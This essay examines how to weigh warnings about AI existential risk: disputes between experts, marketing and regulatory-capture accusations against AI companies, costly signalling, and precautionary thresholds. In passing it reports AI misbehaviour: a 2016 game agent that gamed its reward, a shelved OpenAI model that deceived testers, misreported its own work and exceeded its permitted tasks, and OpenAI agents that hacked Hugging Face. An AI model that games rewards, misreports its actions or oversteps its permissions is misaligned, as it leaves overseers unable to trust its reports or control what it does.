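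The researchers then paired every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, which made 9,182 pairs. In 82% of them the conclusions contradicted each other. For these pairs they looked for the root disagreements, the ones that would survive if the speakers settled everything else. If people simply quarrelled over whatever they talked about most, each kind of premise would cause disagreement in proportion to how often it came up. It did not:

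| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| How causes lead to effects | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Facts about the present | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Disputes over definitions account for the small remainder. As an example, the researchers compare Yann LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks controlling superintelligence is impossible in the long run. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a serious failure. LeCun expects capability to grow gradually, so that countermeasures keep up, and imagines personal AI assistants that block manipulative AIs much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent safety to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that it would require the most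 complex software ever written to run without bugs for a century or more, with no second attempt after a fatal failure.

Podcast guests leave many of their values unstated, so the analysis might miss moral disagreements. The researchers reply that their method infers unstated premises, and that when they applied it to arguments about AI companions, values accounted for about a third of the disagreements. That is reasonable, but some doubt remains. Hardly any guest would call extinction acceptable, yet people may still differ over how much risk a cure for cancer is worth. The corpus also comes from a single show that leans technical.

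If the result holds more widely, it explains why a warning like Coxon's left so many experts unmoved. He reported that the people building AI were afraid and how soon they feared the worst could happen. A listener who shares LeCun's view learned about the mood at Anthropic, but not about whether AI capabilities will outpace countermeasures. Evidence can in principle settle such a question, and the researchers are hopeful about that, but they note that an earlier project produced little agreement after months of structured discussion between opposing experts.

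Arguments about AI can turn into arguments about the people making them. In autumn 2026 the psychologist Steven Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander exchanged open letters on AI. Pinker had argued that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and can know only what observation and experiment allow. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answered that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3 and that some later model will surpass humans. But he also accused Pinker of having doubted each coming advance since 2019, and called his public writing on the subject "dishonorable". Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, distinguished AI safety from AI doom. Alexander's complaint about past predictions is fair to raise, because a forecaster's past errors affect how much to trust the next forecast, but whether Pinker has acted honourably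 has no bearing on what GPT-9 will do.

### Ready-made ways of hearing

Few listeners work through any of this; most recognise a warning as a familiar type and respond to the type. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) studied this habit through 57 interviews with 44 AI professionals, held in 2021 and 2023, along with 371,312 newspaper articles and 1.39 million posts from verified Twitter accounts. They found people arguing over whether AI is a tool or more like a coworker, much as in Field's clusters, and over whether to slow or speed up its development. Interviewees who discussed moral questions tended to stress either the benefits or the risks, seldom both.

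An interviewee identified as Sergio said that when he hears "catastrophic" or any other big, alarming word, "I switch off completely". He also dismissed talk of AI as a coworker as "more a marketing ploy". Anthis and colleagues point out that anyone who wants to dismiss hype or fearmongering can call it a Silicon Valley marketing ploy, an explanation that seems more plausible since Theranos, a start-up that exaggerated what its technology could do. Someone who hears a warning this way reaches the same position as listener B without estimating anything. The interviewees were English-speaking volunteers recruited through LinkedIn, so Sergio is evidence that such listeners exist in the field, but not of how common they are.

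People can also hear only part of a warning. The researchers give the example of "Superintelligence is coming, so we need to enact strict regulation", from which investors may hear only "Superintelligence is coming". Sam Altman has said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI and has long argued for slowing AI down, was critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

### Who counts as an expert

How much weight a speaker's fear deserves depends partly on whether the speaker is an expert, which people also dispute. In 1983 the sociologist Thomas Gieryn used the term "boundary work" for scientists' efforts to separate science from everything else, often to win or keep authority. One of his cases was John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who stressed that science was practical when his rivals were clergymen and that it was pure and theoretical when they were engineers.

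In September Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington and a prominent critic of AI, objected to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", according to Prospect. By this account, journalists believe people from the industry too readily, whether they promise utopia or extinction, and ignore the critics or label them sceptics. They treat building a system as a qualification for predicting what it will do to civilisation. Bender has a personal interest in the point, since TIME reports that she considers herself first a linguist and not an AI researcher. A reporter who consults only people who build AI would leave her out, although the systems in question are models of language.

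Critics also try to define who counts as an expert. In their September newsletter, Bender and colleagues put the word "whistleblower" in quotation marks, called the evidence for the doom scenarios "thin", and offered anxious readers a list drawn largely from fellow critics. Safety researchers judge expertise by knowledge of the safety literature. Field quotes Yampolskiy's remark that a software developer is not necessarily a cybersecurity expert, and applies it to AI researchers who don't know that literature. But Field tested familiarity using the literature's own terms, including "coherent extrapolated volition", the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser. Only 8% knew the term well or fairly well. The safety researchers knew less than their colleagues about some of the harder ideas in machine learning. If Field had asked about epidemiology or power grids,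 the unfamiliar group might have been quite different.

### The insider's bind

People inside AI companies have information that nobody else can see, but they also have money and reputations at stake. Outsiders usually have less at stake and much less information.

Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers soften their words for the press but express fear in private. Samuel Marks, his former colleague, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*. Trusting listeners conclude that those who know most worry most, while suspicious ones note that senior people also tend to own more shares and have spent longer among colleagues who think alike. Neither group can check, because they didn't hear the private conversations. Insiders who speak frankly in public also meet suspicion. Axios found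 that people widely took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or calculated marketing ahead of Anthropic's share sale.

Coxon gave up unvested shares by leaving Anthropic, and people seldom give up money for a warning they don't believe, so his words deserve somewhat more weight than the same words from someone still collecting a salary. But he also lost access to new inside information about the company when he left.

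In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) says he thinks Coxon is well placed to describe what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe, but that some of his other claims lie outside his expertise and the media rarely tell the two apart. Even if the posts fully convince a listener that many staff fear extinction, how far this should raise the listener's estimate of the danger depends on how much likelier that fear would be if the danger were real. Worried people may choose this work, so the fear might be common in either case, say with probability 0.9 if the danger is real and 0.6 if it is not. The listener who began at 5% should then move only to about 7%.

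Outside inspection can ease the problem. TechCentral.ie reports that Anthropic refused to let Britain's AI Security Institute test its Mythos 5.1 model before release, so outsiders have to rely on the company's account. OpenAI did let outside researchers study the Hugging Face hack, which let Cotra and her critics argue about what the agents had done.

### What a 10% is

Even listeners who trust Hubinger may misunderstand his figure of more than 10%. Axios explains that inside an AI lab, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. To everyone else, Axios says, it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

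Passengers told that a plane has a 10% chance of crashing would take the figure as a hazard rate, a frequency of failure that engineers work out by counting accidents or testing parts. Nobody has a comparable count for human extinction. A researcher who can't choose between one theory that puts the chance at 1% and another that puts it at 19% will give the same 10% estimate as an engineer who has watched 100 of 1,000 engines fail.

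New evidence affects the two figures differently. If one more engine passes its test, the engineer still says 10%. If a safety experiment gives a result that is twice as likely under the reassuring theory as under the alarming one, the researcher should lower the estimate to 7%, and the opposite result should raise it to 13%. An estimate like the researcher's can change a great deal in a year without anyone having been careless. It also does not mean a steady risk of about 1% a year starting now, since Hubinger was not worried about present models.

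Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute is among those who doubt such numbers. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* likens them to late-night talk in a student dormitory, with each insider announcing a favourite percentage for something nobody has a framework to estimate. This is a good reason not to treat 10% as more exact than 5% or 20%.

Deep uncertainty is not reassuring, though. If a passenger learns that Boeing's one-in-ten estimate reflects ignorance rather than test results, they still have good reason to stay off the plane, and more reason than before to ask for tests.

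Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September, warned about AI without giving a percentage. He wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that "most people could die". A listener who disagrees with that warning can say which step is wrong.

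## Do AI companies warn of danger in order to sell?

Two days after Coxon's post, Jensen Huang said the purpose of AI fears was to generate cybersecurity business, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). Critics who suspect AI companies of warning for profit have two motives in mind, and a company could have one without the other. Some think a frightening product attracts customers and investors. Others think warnings frighten voters and lead to rules that shut out smaller rivals, a form of regulatory capture, in which regulation ends up serving the firms it governs.

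### Danger as an advertisement

The marketing accusation has four steps:

1. A technology that could destroy civilisation must be extremely powerful.
2. Customers and investors pay more for powerful technology.
3. A company that warns about its own AI therefore makes more money.
4. The company gives the warning for that reason.

Michael Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, argues for the first three steps in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to list their shares at enormous valuations, and he thinks the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technologies in history. He jokes that an AI that can wipe out civilisation can surely manage your work emails. He does not insist on the last step. He writes that the warnings help the sale "intentional or not", and that the risks may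 be real.

Lee Vinsel's idea of criti-hype, from a 2021 essay, also supports the first step. Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, was mostly criticizing academics and journalists, who in his view spread companies' boasts although they had nothing to sell themselves. Later users of the word often aim it at the companies, as the news site Vice did when it introduced a podcast with Vinsel by remarking that predictions of ruin are what people tell you "when they're selling something".

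In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that people who promise AI will save the world and people who fear it will end the world both credit language models with powers the models lack, which would make the warnings false advertising.

The argument that AI companies warn of danger in order to sell is weakest where it treats danger as a sign of power. Asbestos is dangerous, but that doesn't make it more valuable. Whether a warning can help sell an AI depends on the danger it describes. A warning that an AI can break into any browser also advertises an ability that is valuable to everyone with a browser to protect, but an AI that misreports its own work is simply a worse product.

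Serazio studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. In their commercials, companies show AI organising a book club or helping a child write a fan letter. Fear may sell AI better to investors, who are buying a share in a company's future, than to households.

If fear sold AI, Huang would have good reason to spread it, as the leading seller of AI chips, but he argues against it. He told the *No Priors* podcast in January 2026 that the "doomer narrative" had done a lot of damage and was not helpful to the industry, Gizmodo reported. He also called the intentions of rival chief executives "deeply conflicted", according to the technology site Windows Central.

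Both of his claims can be true if fear helps one firm while hurting the rest. An airline that tells the public how badly other airlines maintain their planes may put people off flying and still fill its own seats. This version of the marketing accusation is stronger because it does not depend on buyers taking danger as a sign of power. The company sells safety, so it needs people to think that safety is scarce. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) describes a debate in which Liron Shapira, a commentator who fears AI himself, made roughly this charge against Anthropic. Shapira agreed that the staff are sincerely worried, but called the company hypocritical because it benefits from presenting safety as a problem while it continues to build AI.

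Some people who warn about AI may want credit rather than money. In a 2023 essay for his firm a16z, the investor Marc Andreessen repeats John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who agonised over the atomic bomb, that some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin. Andreessen thinks some AI researchers do the same.

Huang, too, may be sincere even though he has an interest in dismissing the warnings. Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Axios that Huang is "talking his own book" but is also a genuine optimist. By the same reasoning, Amodei may profit from his warnings and still believe them.

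### Rules that keep rivals out

The second accusation rests on an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle. In the late 1970s he reviewed proposed federal regulations and expected businesses to welcome his efforts to cut the expensive ones, but some were afraid he would succeed. His *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains why, using the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for the laws because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to shut. Regulators are content because the rule is easy to administer.

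Nobody in the story of the Baptists and the bootleggers has to lie about alcohol. The Baptists are sincere, and whether alcohol is harmful doesn't depend on the bootleggers' profits. R Street, a Washington think tank, notes in a review of regulatory capture that such alliances "need not be cynical".

The accusation that AI companies warn of danger to bring about rules that hurt smaller competitors requires more to be true than the accusation that they do it as marketing. The public must believe the warning, and lawmakers must respond with rules. The rules must burden small firms more than large ones, and the large firms must gain more from weaker competition than they spend on compliance. The large firms must also have given the warning with that aim. It is easy to see how rules could burden small firms more. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $7 billion would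 spend about 0.3% of it, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend all of it.

In June 2023, Andreessen warned about chief executives who would profit from "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from start-ups and from open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify (Fortune, 2023). The next month he said on his firm's podcast that big companies wanted competitors to need "fleets of lawyers". His firm would not say which companies he meant (Confino, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’*).

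OpenAI was the obvious company to suspect. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to Congress that an agency license the development of large AI models. The economics site Econlib interpreted the plan as a barrier to entry, though Altman told the same lawmakers that he did not want to slow down smaller start-ups or open-source work. The libertarian magazine *Reason* said that his appeal might be altruistic ("who can know?") but that it also suited him.

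Andreessen stretched Yandle's idea when he wrote that anyone paid a salary or grant to foster AI panic is probably a bootlegger. Yandle's bootleggers gain from a particular rule, but a university researcher gains nothing when a start-up fails. Andreessen's looser standard would also apply to an investor in AI start-ups whose income depends on public confidence in AI. He concedes in the same essay that it "isn't sufficient" to impugn people's motives, and argues that AI has no goals and so cannot want to kill anyone.

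### Sacks against Clark

In October 2025 the accusation came from the White House. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, compared humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes. Clark wrote that when people turn the light on AI, they find a real creature, and that some are spending a great deal of money to persuade everyone it is only clothes. He said he was optimistic about how far the technology would go, but also "deeply afraid".

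David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Axios' *New AI battle*. The quarrel arose from a dispute over state AI laws. The White House had backed a ten-year moratorium on them, which Anthropic opposed. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, and Anthropic then endorsed a California bill, SB 53. Anthropic was the only major AI company to endorse it, according to *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025).

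One sentence in Clark's essay supports Sacks's case. Clark wrote that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things". He openly hoped that public worry would produce rules. But anyone who believed the danger was real would hope for the same, and the rules he described would apply to companies like his own. He urged people worried about jobs to force AI companies to share economic data, and people worried about misaligned systems to force the companies to publish details.

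The contents of SB 53 are the best evidence on whether this was capture. Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, says that the law requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption, and its own revenue was then running at $7 billion a year. A rule that start-ups don't have to follow cannot keep them out of the market, so the part of the capture charge about small firms fails. Amodei adds that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers.

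A weaker suspicion of self-interest remains. Anthropic had been publishing safety protocols since 2023, so the law required little extra work, and endorsing it earned the company a reputation for responsibility. Altman's 2023 licensing proposal is more open to the charge, because a newcomer might have needed permission before it could build a large model.

### What the defenders answer

Albergotti, the technology editor of Semafor, wrote after the quarrel that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He based this on long experience of corporate spin, which is a weak argument, but there is also documentary evidence.

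Clark and Amodei were worried about AI before they had anything to sell. In December 2016, when both worked at OpenAI, then a non-profit with no commercial product, they published a post about an AI they had trained to score points in a boat-racing video game. The AI found it could score more by circling in the middle of the course and hitting the same targets, setting its boat on fire as it went, than by finishing the race. Amodei said at the time that he loved the boat because "it explains the safety problem". In his 2025 essay, Clark makes the same argument about chatbots, which developers train to score well on some measure of helpfulness. He also recalls walking round the OpenAI office with Amodei in the GPT-2 years, "a little frightened" by the progress they foresaw.

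This reply shows that Anthropic's leaders did not invent their fears for a share sale. It does less to explain why the company chooses to publicise those fears when it could talk about many other things. A company will spend more on publicising a sincere belief if doing so brings in money. Even in 2016, OpenAI needed donors and recruits, and worry about the future gives people a reason to donate or join.

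The warnings have also hurt the companies in some ways. Axios judged that Anthropic's work on regulation might help it recruit researchers who care about safety but would not help it in Trump's Washington. The technology site 404 Media thought Amodei's statement was designed to calm investors who had watched a senior official attack the company. If a firm's warnings worked purely as advertising, it would not have to reassure its investors about them. In 2026 the warnings contributed to the backlash that Gavin Baker complained of, and Senator Moreno used them against Amodei.

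Moreno's question about selling shares while warning of extinction has a partly legal answer. American companies that offer shares to the public must describe the risks that could make the investment fail, and investors can sue over an important omission, so lawyers list everything from lawsuits to earthquakes. A sentence about catastrophic AI in such a document is a legal disclosure, and cynics are wrong to call it a sales pitch. It is also weak evidence of sincere fear, because a company with no such fear would include it on legal advice.

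A claim that benefits the speaker can still be true. A roofer who tells you that your roof is about to leak wants the job, so it makes sense to check the roof yourself or call a second roofer. Blix and Glimmer, harsh critics of the industry, argue in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* that calling doomerism advertising is "dangerously inadequate" for understanding what AI is already doing to politics and jobs.

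### What a warner stands to lose

Costly signalling is a standard way for economists and biologists to decide when to believe an interested party. Michael Spence developed it in 1973 to explain why employers might value a degree even if students learned nothing useful, as long as the degree was harder for less productive workers to get. A signal is informative when sending it requires a sacrifice that a bluffer would be unwilling to make.

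Suppose a warning brings a company $100 million in extra sales and investment. A company that doesn't believe the warning will give it only if it costs less than $100 million in delayed products, hostile politicians and lost customers. A company that does believe it also values the harm it might prevent at, say, $500 million, so it will give the warning if it costs less than $600 million. If the warning costs $50 million, both companies give it, and listeners can't tell which one believes it. If it costs $300 million, only the believer gives it. If it costs $700 million, neither does, even if the danger is real.

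A penalty for false alarms also deters bluffing companies more than sincere ones, because a company that knows its warning is empty expects to be caught, while one that believes its warning expects to be proved right. But this works only if the warning can be proved false by some date or on some test, so it would not deter empty warnings about human extinction.

Two questions to ask about a warning are what the company loses if people believe it and what the company loses if the warning turns out to be wrong. The answers differ considerably across three episodes in which a company called its own model dangerous.

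#### GPT-2, 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 and released a much smaller version. Clark, then its policy director, helped to explain the decision. The warning carried little risk for OpenAI, whether or not it was right. OpenAI had no customers to disappoint, and its text generator got newspaper coverage around the world. Researchers complained that they could not check the company's results, and people have teased OpenAI about the warning for seven years.

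A company that didn't believe its own warning could easily have withheld GPT-2 for a time. Within six months of the warning, OpenAI had also created a profit-seeking arm and secured a $1 billion investment from Microsoft, although nobody has shown that the alarm attracted Microsoft more than the quality of the model did. In OpenAI's favour, it released larger versions in stages, published the full model in November 2019, and reported that it had found no strong evidence of misuse, which a company that wanted only to raise alarm had little reason to announce.

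#### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Under the name Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered the organisations it had chosen to use Mythos Preview up to $100 million in credits for securing their software. That was about five days of revenue at Anthropic's October 2025 rate, and the credits cost Anthropic less than their face value because running a model costs a company less than it charges. The publicity was worth a lot. By May major companies and governments were "clamoring" for access to such models, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). In this case, the first three steps of the marketing accusation are correct.

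Being wrong would have hurt Anthropic more than it hurt OpenAI in 2019, because Anthropic had made specific claims and given the model to people who could contradict them, and some did. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, software that other AI tools had already searched heavily, and curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it did better than those tools. In May, Insurance Journal published *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), though a Cisco executive told it that the model scanned code much faster and helped experts cut down on false alarms. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host whom critics had accused of alarmism about Mythos, put the chance that its abilities had been overstated at 50/50 in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* (Wiblin).

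The fullest check is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It separates two skills that Anthropic had claimed together, both of which an attack needs. Finding a vulnerability means spotting a weakness in a program. Exploiting it means working out the exact input that lets an attacker use the weakness, for example to run their own code.

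Anthropic was right about Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks and found the model roughly 7 months ahead of the trend (plausible range 3 to 13 months) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead. Sceptics had called the two models equal, but some of their comparisons used an early version of Mythos, and others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum, which hides any difference.

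The evidence on Mythos's ability to find flaws is mixed. The number of serious vulnerabilities on record across 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also sharply increased spending on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. Epoch AI judges that Mythos was very good at finding flaws but that earlier models were too, and that its real advantages were that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws matter.

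Several of the companies that praised Mythos sell security, which gives Huang's remark about cybersecurity business some force. But *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, which does not sell security, also calls the model "a step up". In one of the institute's simulated attacks, Mythos completed the attack on 3 of 10 attempts, and every other model failed each time. The reason to believe Anthropic's warning is that outsiders tested it and much of it held up. Anthropic lost too little by giving the warning, compared with the rewards, to prove much about its motive.

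#### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

OpenAI warned of danger and promoted a product in the same announcement when it launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". It was the first model the company had rated "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Buyers could read the rating as a warning or as evidence of the model's ability.

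On 28 September, the day before its conference for software developers, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always accurately report what it had done, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. It also went beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off. The new model was less "lazy" when a task got hard, and Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* explains that OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

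This warning has little value as an advertisement, because no business wants an assistant that oversteps its instructions and misreports the result. OpenAI also gave up sales of a finished product while it was preparing to list its shares, and it bears the loss if its safety team was too cautious. Of the three episodes, a company that was bluffing would be least likely to copy this one.

The shelving shows that OpenAI takes these faults seriously, but it does not prove that the company fears catastrophe. A company might hold back an unreliable product simply because customers would complain or sue, and OpenAI did not mention extinction.

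### Evidence that would settle it

A company that warns of danger in order to sell should be calmer in private than in public. Coxon described more alarm in private than in public, which is the most direct evidence available against the marketing accusation, at least as it applies to extinction. However, outsiders can't check his account. Internal emails would be better evidence, but they usually become public only through lawsuits or leaks.

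Occasionally an insider says which motive counts for more. In 2023 OpenAI declined to publish technical details of its GPT-4 model, citing both competition and safety. Fortune quoted Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side".

Lobbying records are another way to check whether a company wants rules, because one that does should also ask for them in private. In June 2023, TIME reported, based on documents it had obtained from the European Commission, that OpenAI had pressed officials to lighten parts of the European Union's AI Act while Altman was travelling the world calling for regulation. This counts against his sincerity about regulation, but also against the capture theory, since a company that hoped to benefit from heavy rules would not have tried to lighten them.

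Andreessen advises watching what the builders do, which in August 2026 was awkward for Anthropic, the company best known for its warnings. OpenAI says that it paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the Hugging Face hack, and held back certain larger runs until 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that days before OpenAI announced its new precautions, Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it to carry on. Less than a month later Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. An executive who fears that rivals will overtake him might sincerely call for a slowdown while carrying on, and one who wants his rivals to slow down first might do the same. OpenAI had just let its agents break into another company, so it would have had reason to stop and repair its defences whatever it thought about superintelligence.

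The timing of AI companies' warnings is weaker evidence of a sales motive than it looks. Critics point out that alarming announcements tend to come with new models and share sales. But companies discover what a model can do when they test it before release, so honest warnings would also cluster around launches.

The most practical test of a company's warnings is whether it names in advance the result that would stop a release, and then lets outsiders test for that result. OpenAI's "critical" rating is partly a commitment of this kind, but OpenAI rates its own models. Anthropic let the AI Security Institute examine Mythos Preview, and the institute's findings did more for Anthropic's credibility than the company's own announcement could. Anthropic gave up that advantage when it refused to allow the same for Mythos 5.1.

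## How sure must someone be before raising an alarm, and what do false alarms cost?

*Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a June 2023 editorial in Nature, said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and asked for serious discussion of "actual risks". It argued that warnings of extinction do harm in two ways. Talk of an all-powerful machine spurs nations to compete for it, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.

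Both reasons are about the effects of discussing the danger, not how likely it is. The philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly objected within a month in *Nature and the Machines* (2023). In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), Price turned the objection into a general principle, that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He takes no side on whether AI will kill everyone. He argues that the editors could dismiss the idea only if they were extremely sure it was wrong, and that they had nothing like the expertise to be so sure.

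People already require more or less evidence depending on how harmful a mistake would be. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who compares emergency rooms with criminal courts. A doctor admits many patients with harmless chest pain to avoid sending home one who is having a heart attack, while a court lets some guilty people go to avoid jailing an innocent one.

His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had stiffened the O-rings, rubber seals in the booster rockets. Six months earlier, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, which supplied the rockets, had warned his managers of a catastrophe. On the eve of the launch, he and four colleagues argued for hours against flying. Thiokol at first recommended a delay, but NASA officials said they were "appalled", and Thiokol's managers overruled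 their engineers.

NASA's management told the Challenger inquiry that it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, which would mean losing about one shuttle in 270 years of daily flights. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the inquiry, asked the engineers, who put the risk at about 1 in 100. The shuttles eventually flew 135 missions and two were lost, or about 1 in 68.

Price admits that the comparison with AI is loose. Boisjoly's team had designed the part they were worried about, whereas nobody has yet built the superintelligence that worries AI researchers. NASA also had procedures for hearing engineers' objections, though they failed that night. In 2024, Price saw no comparable institution for AI.

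### The arithmetic of the bar

To state the principle mathematically, let *p* be the probability that the harm happens if nobody acts, *L* the loss if it does, and *C* the cost of acting. Suppose for now that acting prevents the whole loss. Doing nothing then has an expected loss of *p* × *L*, so acting is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or when *p* is greater than *C* ÷ *L*. If the loss is 100 times the cost of acting, acting is worthwhile at any probability above 1%.

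The threshold depends on the action. Imagine a town below an ageing dam, whose collapse would do $500 million of harm, counting lives. Evacuating the town would prevent all of it and cost $5 million. An inspection that reliably shows whether the dam is failing would cost $50,000. The expected costs are:

| Chance of collapse | Do nothing | Inspect, and evacuate only if the dam is failing | Evacuate at once |
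|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | $25,000 | $50,250 | $5 million |
| 1 in 200 | $2.5 million | $75,000 | $5 million |
| 1 in 20 | $25 million | $300,000 | $5 million |

Inspecting the dam is better than doing nothing once the chance of collapse reaches about 1 in 10,000, while evacuating is better than doing nothing only above 1%. So someone with only a slight suspicion is right to call for an inspection but not an evacuation. Even at 1 in 20, inspecting first is much cheaper, provided the dam will hold until the inspector has finished. The case for drastic action without further study therefore depends on there being too little time to study the danger, as well as on the danger being serious.

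People arguing over AI warnings often blur this difference. The employees who signed the July 2026 letter asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible, which has little downside and so needs only a low probability of harm to justify it. Coxon's temporary ban on making models more capable needs a higher probability. *Nature*'s editors rejected the discussion itself, which has about the least downside of any action. Price's argument is hard to answer as a case against their position, but it gives much less support to a ban.

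Suppose that each of 8 billion lives is valued at $1 million, a low figure by government standards, and that slowing AI for a year costs the world $1 trillion. If the slowdown were certain to prevent extinction, the formula would give a threshold of 1 in 8,000. No one-year slowdown could be certain to do that, and if it had a one in ten chance, the threshold would rise to 1 in 800.

If AI brings the cures that Amodei hopes for, delaying them would also lead to deaths. Suppose 10 million people die because of a year's delay. At the same $1 million a life, the cost of the slowdown rises to $11 trillion and the threshold to about 1.4%. Hubinger, who puts the danger above 10%, should still want the slowdown, while someone who puts it at 0.5% should not. Neither has reasoned badly.

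A slowdown could make catastrophe more likely if it let a less careful developer take the lead. In that case, the slowdown would not be justified, however likely catastrophe was.

### Tiny chances and made-up numbers

If a large enough loss can justify action at a tiny probability, anyone can justify any demand by describing a large enough loss. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, a name Eliezer Yudkowsky coined in 2007. In Nick Bostrom's version, an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a far greater reward. Pascal thinks the man is almost certainly lying. But whatever tiny probability he gives the promise, the mugger can name a reward big enough to make the expected value favour handing over the wallet.

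Price calls the objection reasonable but irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities that researchers state are far from tiny. This answers only part of the objection, since a mugger can state a large probability as easily as a large reward. What matters is whether there are reasons behind the number. Price also relies on the expertise of those who raise the concern, which is also in dispute.

The calculation above offers a better defence because it counts only people alive today. The probability it requires is between 1 in 8,000 and 1 in 70, depending on the assumptions, and safety engineers routinely deal with risks of that size. Pascal's mugging becomes a problem when a warner also counts the trillions of people who might live in future. The threshold then falls so low that almost any story about extinction meets it, and the argument can no longer be used to tell good warnings from bad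 ones.

A related complaint is that the formula can't be used because nobody can measure the probability of AI catastrophe. Price replies that the *Challenger* engineers had no large trials to draw on either, and that risk managers routinely have to use rough expert judgments because doing nothing is also a choice. The comparison is a little generous to AI, since the engineers could examine real seals damaged on earlier flights. But using the formula only requires knowing whether the probability is above or below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.1%, it makes no difference whether the true figure is 3% or 15%. With a threshold of 8%, those two figures lead to opposite conclusions, so an invented number could decide whether a government spends a trillion dollars.

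Sceptics also have to allow for the chance that they are mistaken. A sceptic might put the danger at one in a million but give a 5% chance that the researchers who say 10% understand it better. The sceptic's overall estimate should then be about 0.5%, or 5,000 times higher. To keep that estimate too low to justify a modest precaution, the sceptic must be nearly certain that the worried experts are wrong.

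### Why a good warner is usually wrong

Anyone who follows the formula will raise many false alarms. If ten independent dangers each have a 10% chance of being real and are each bad enough to justify a warning, on average nine of the ten warnings will be false. But the chance that at least one danger is real is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, so staying silent about all ten would be reckless.

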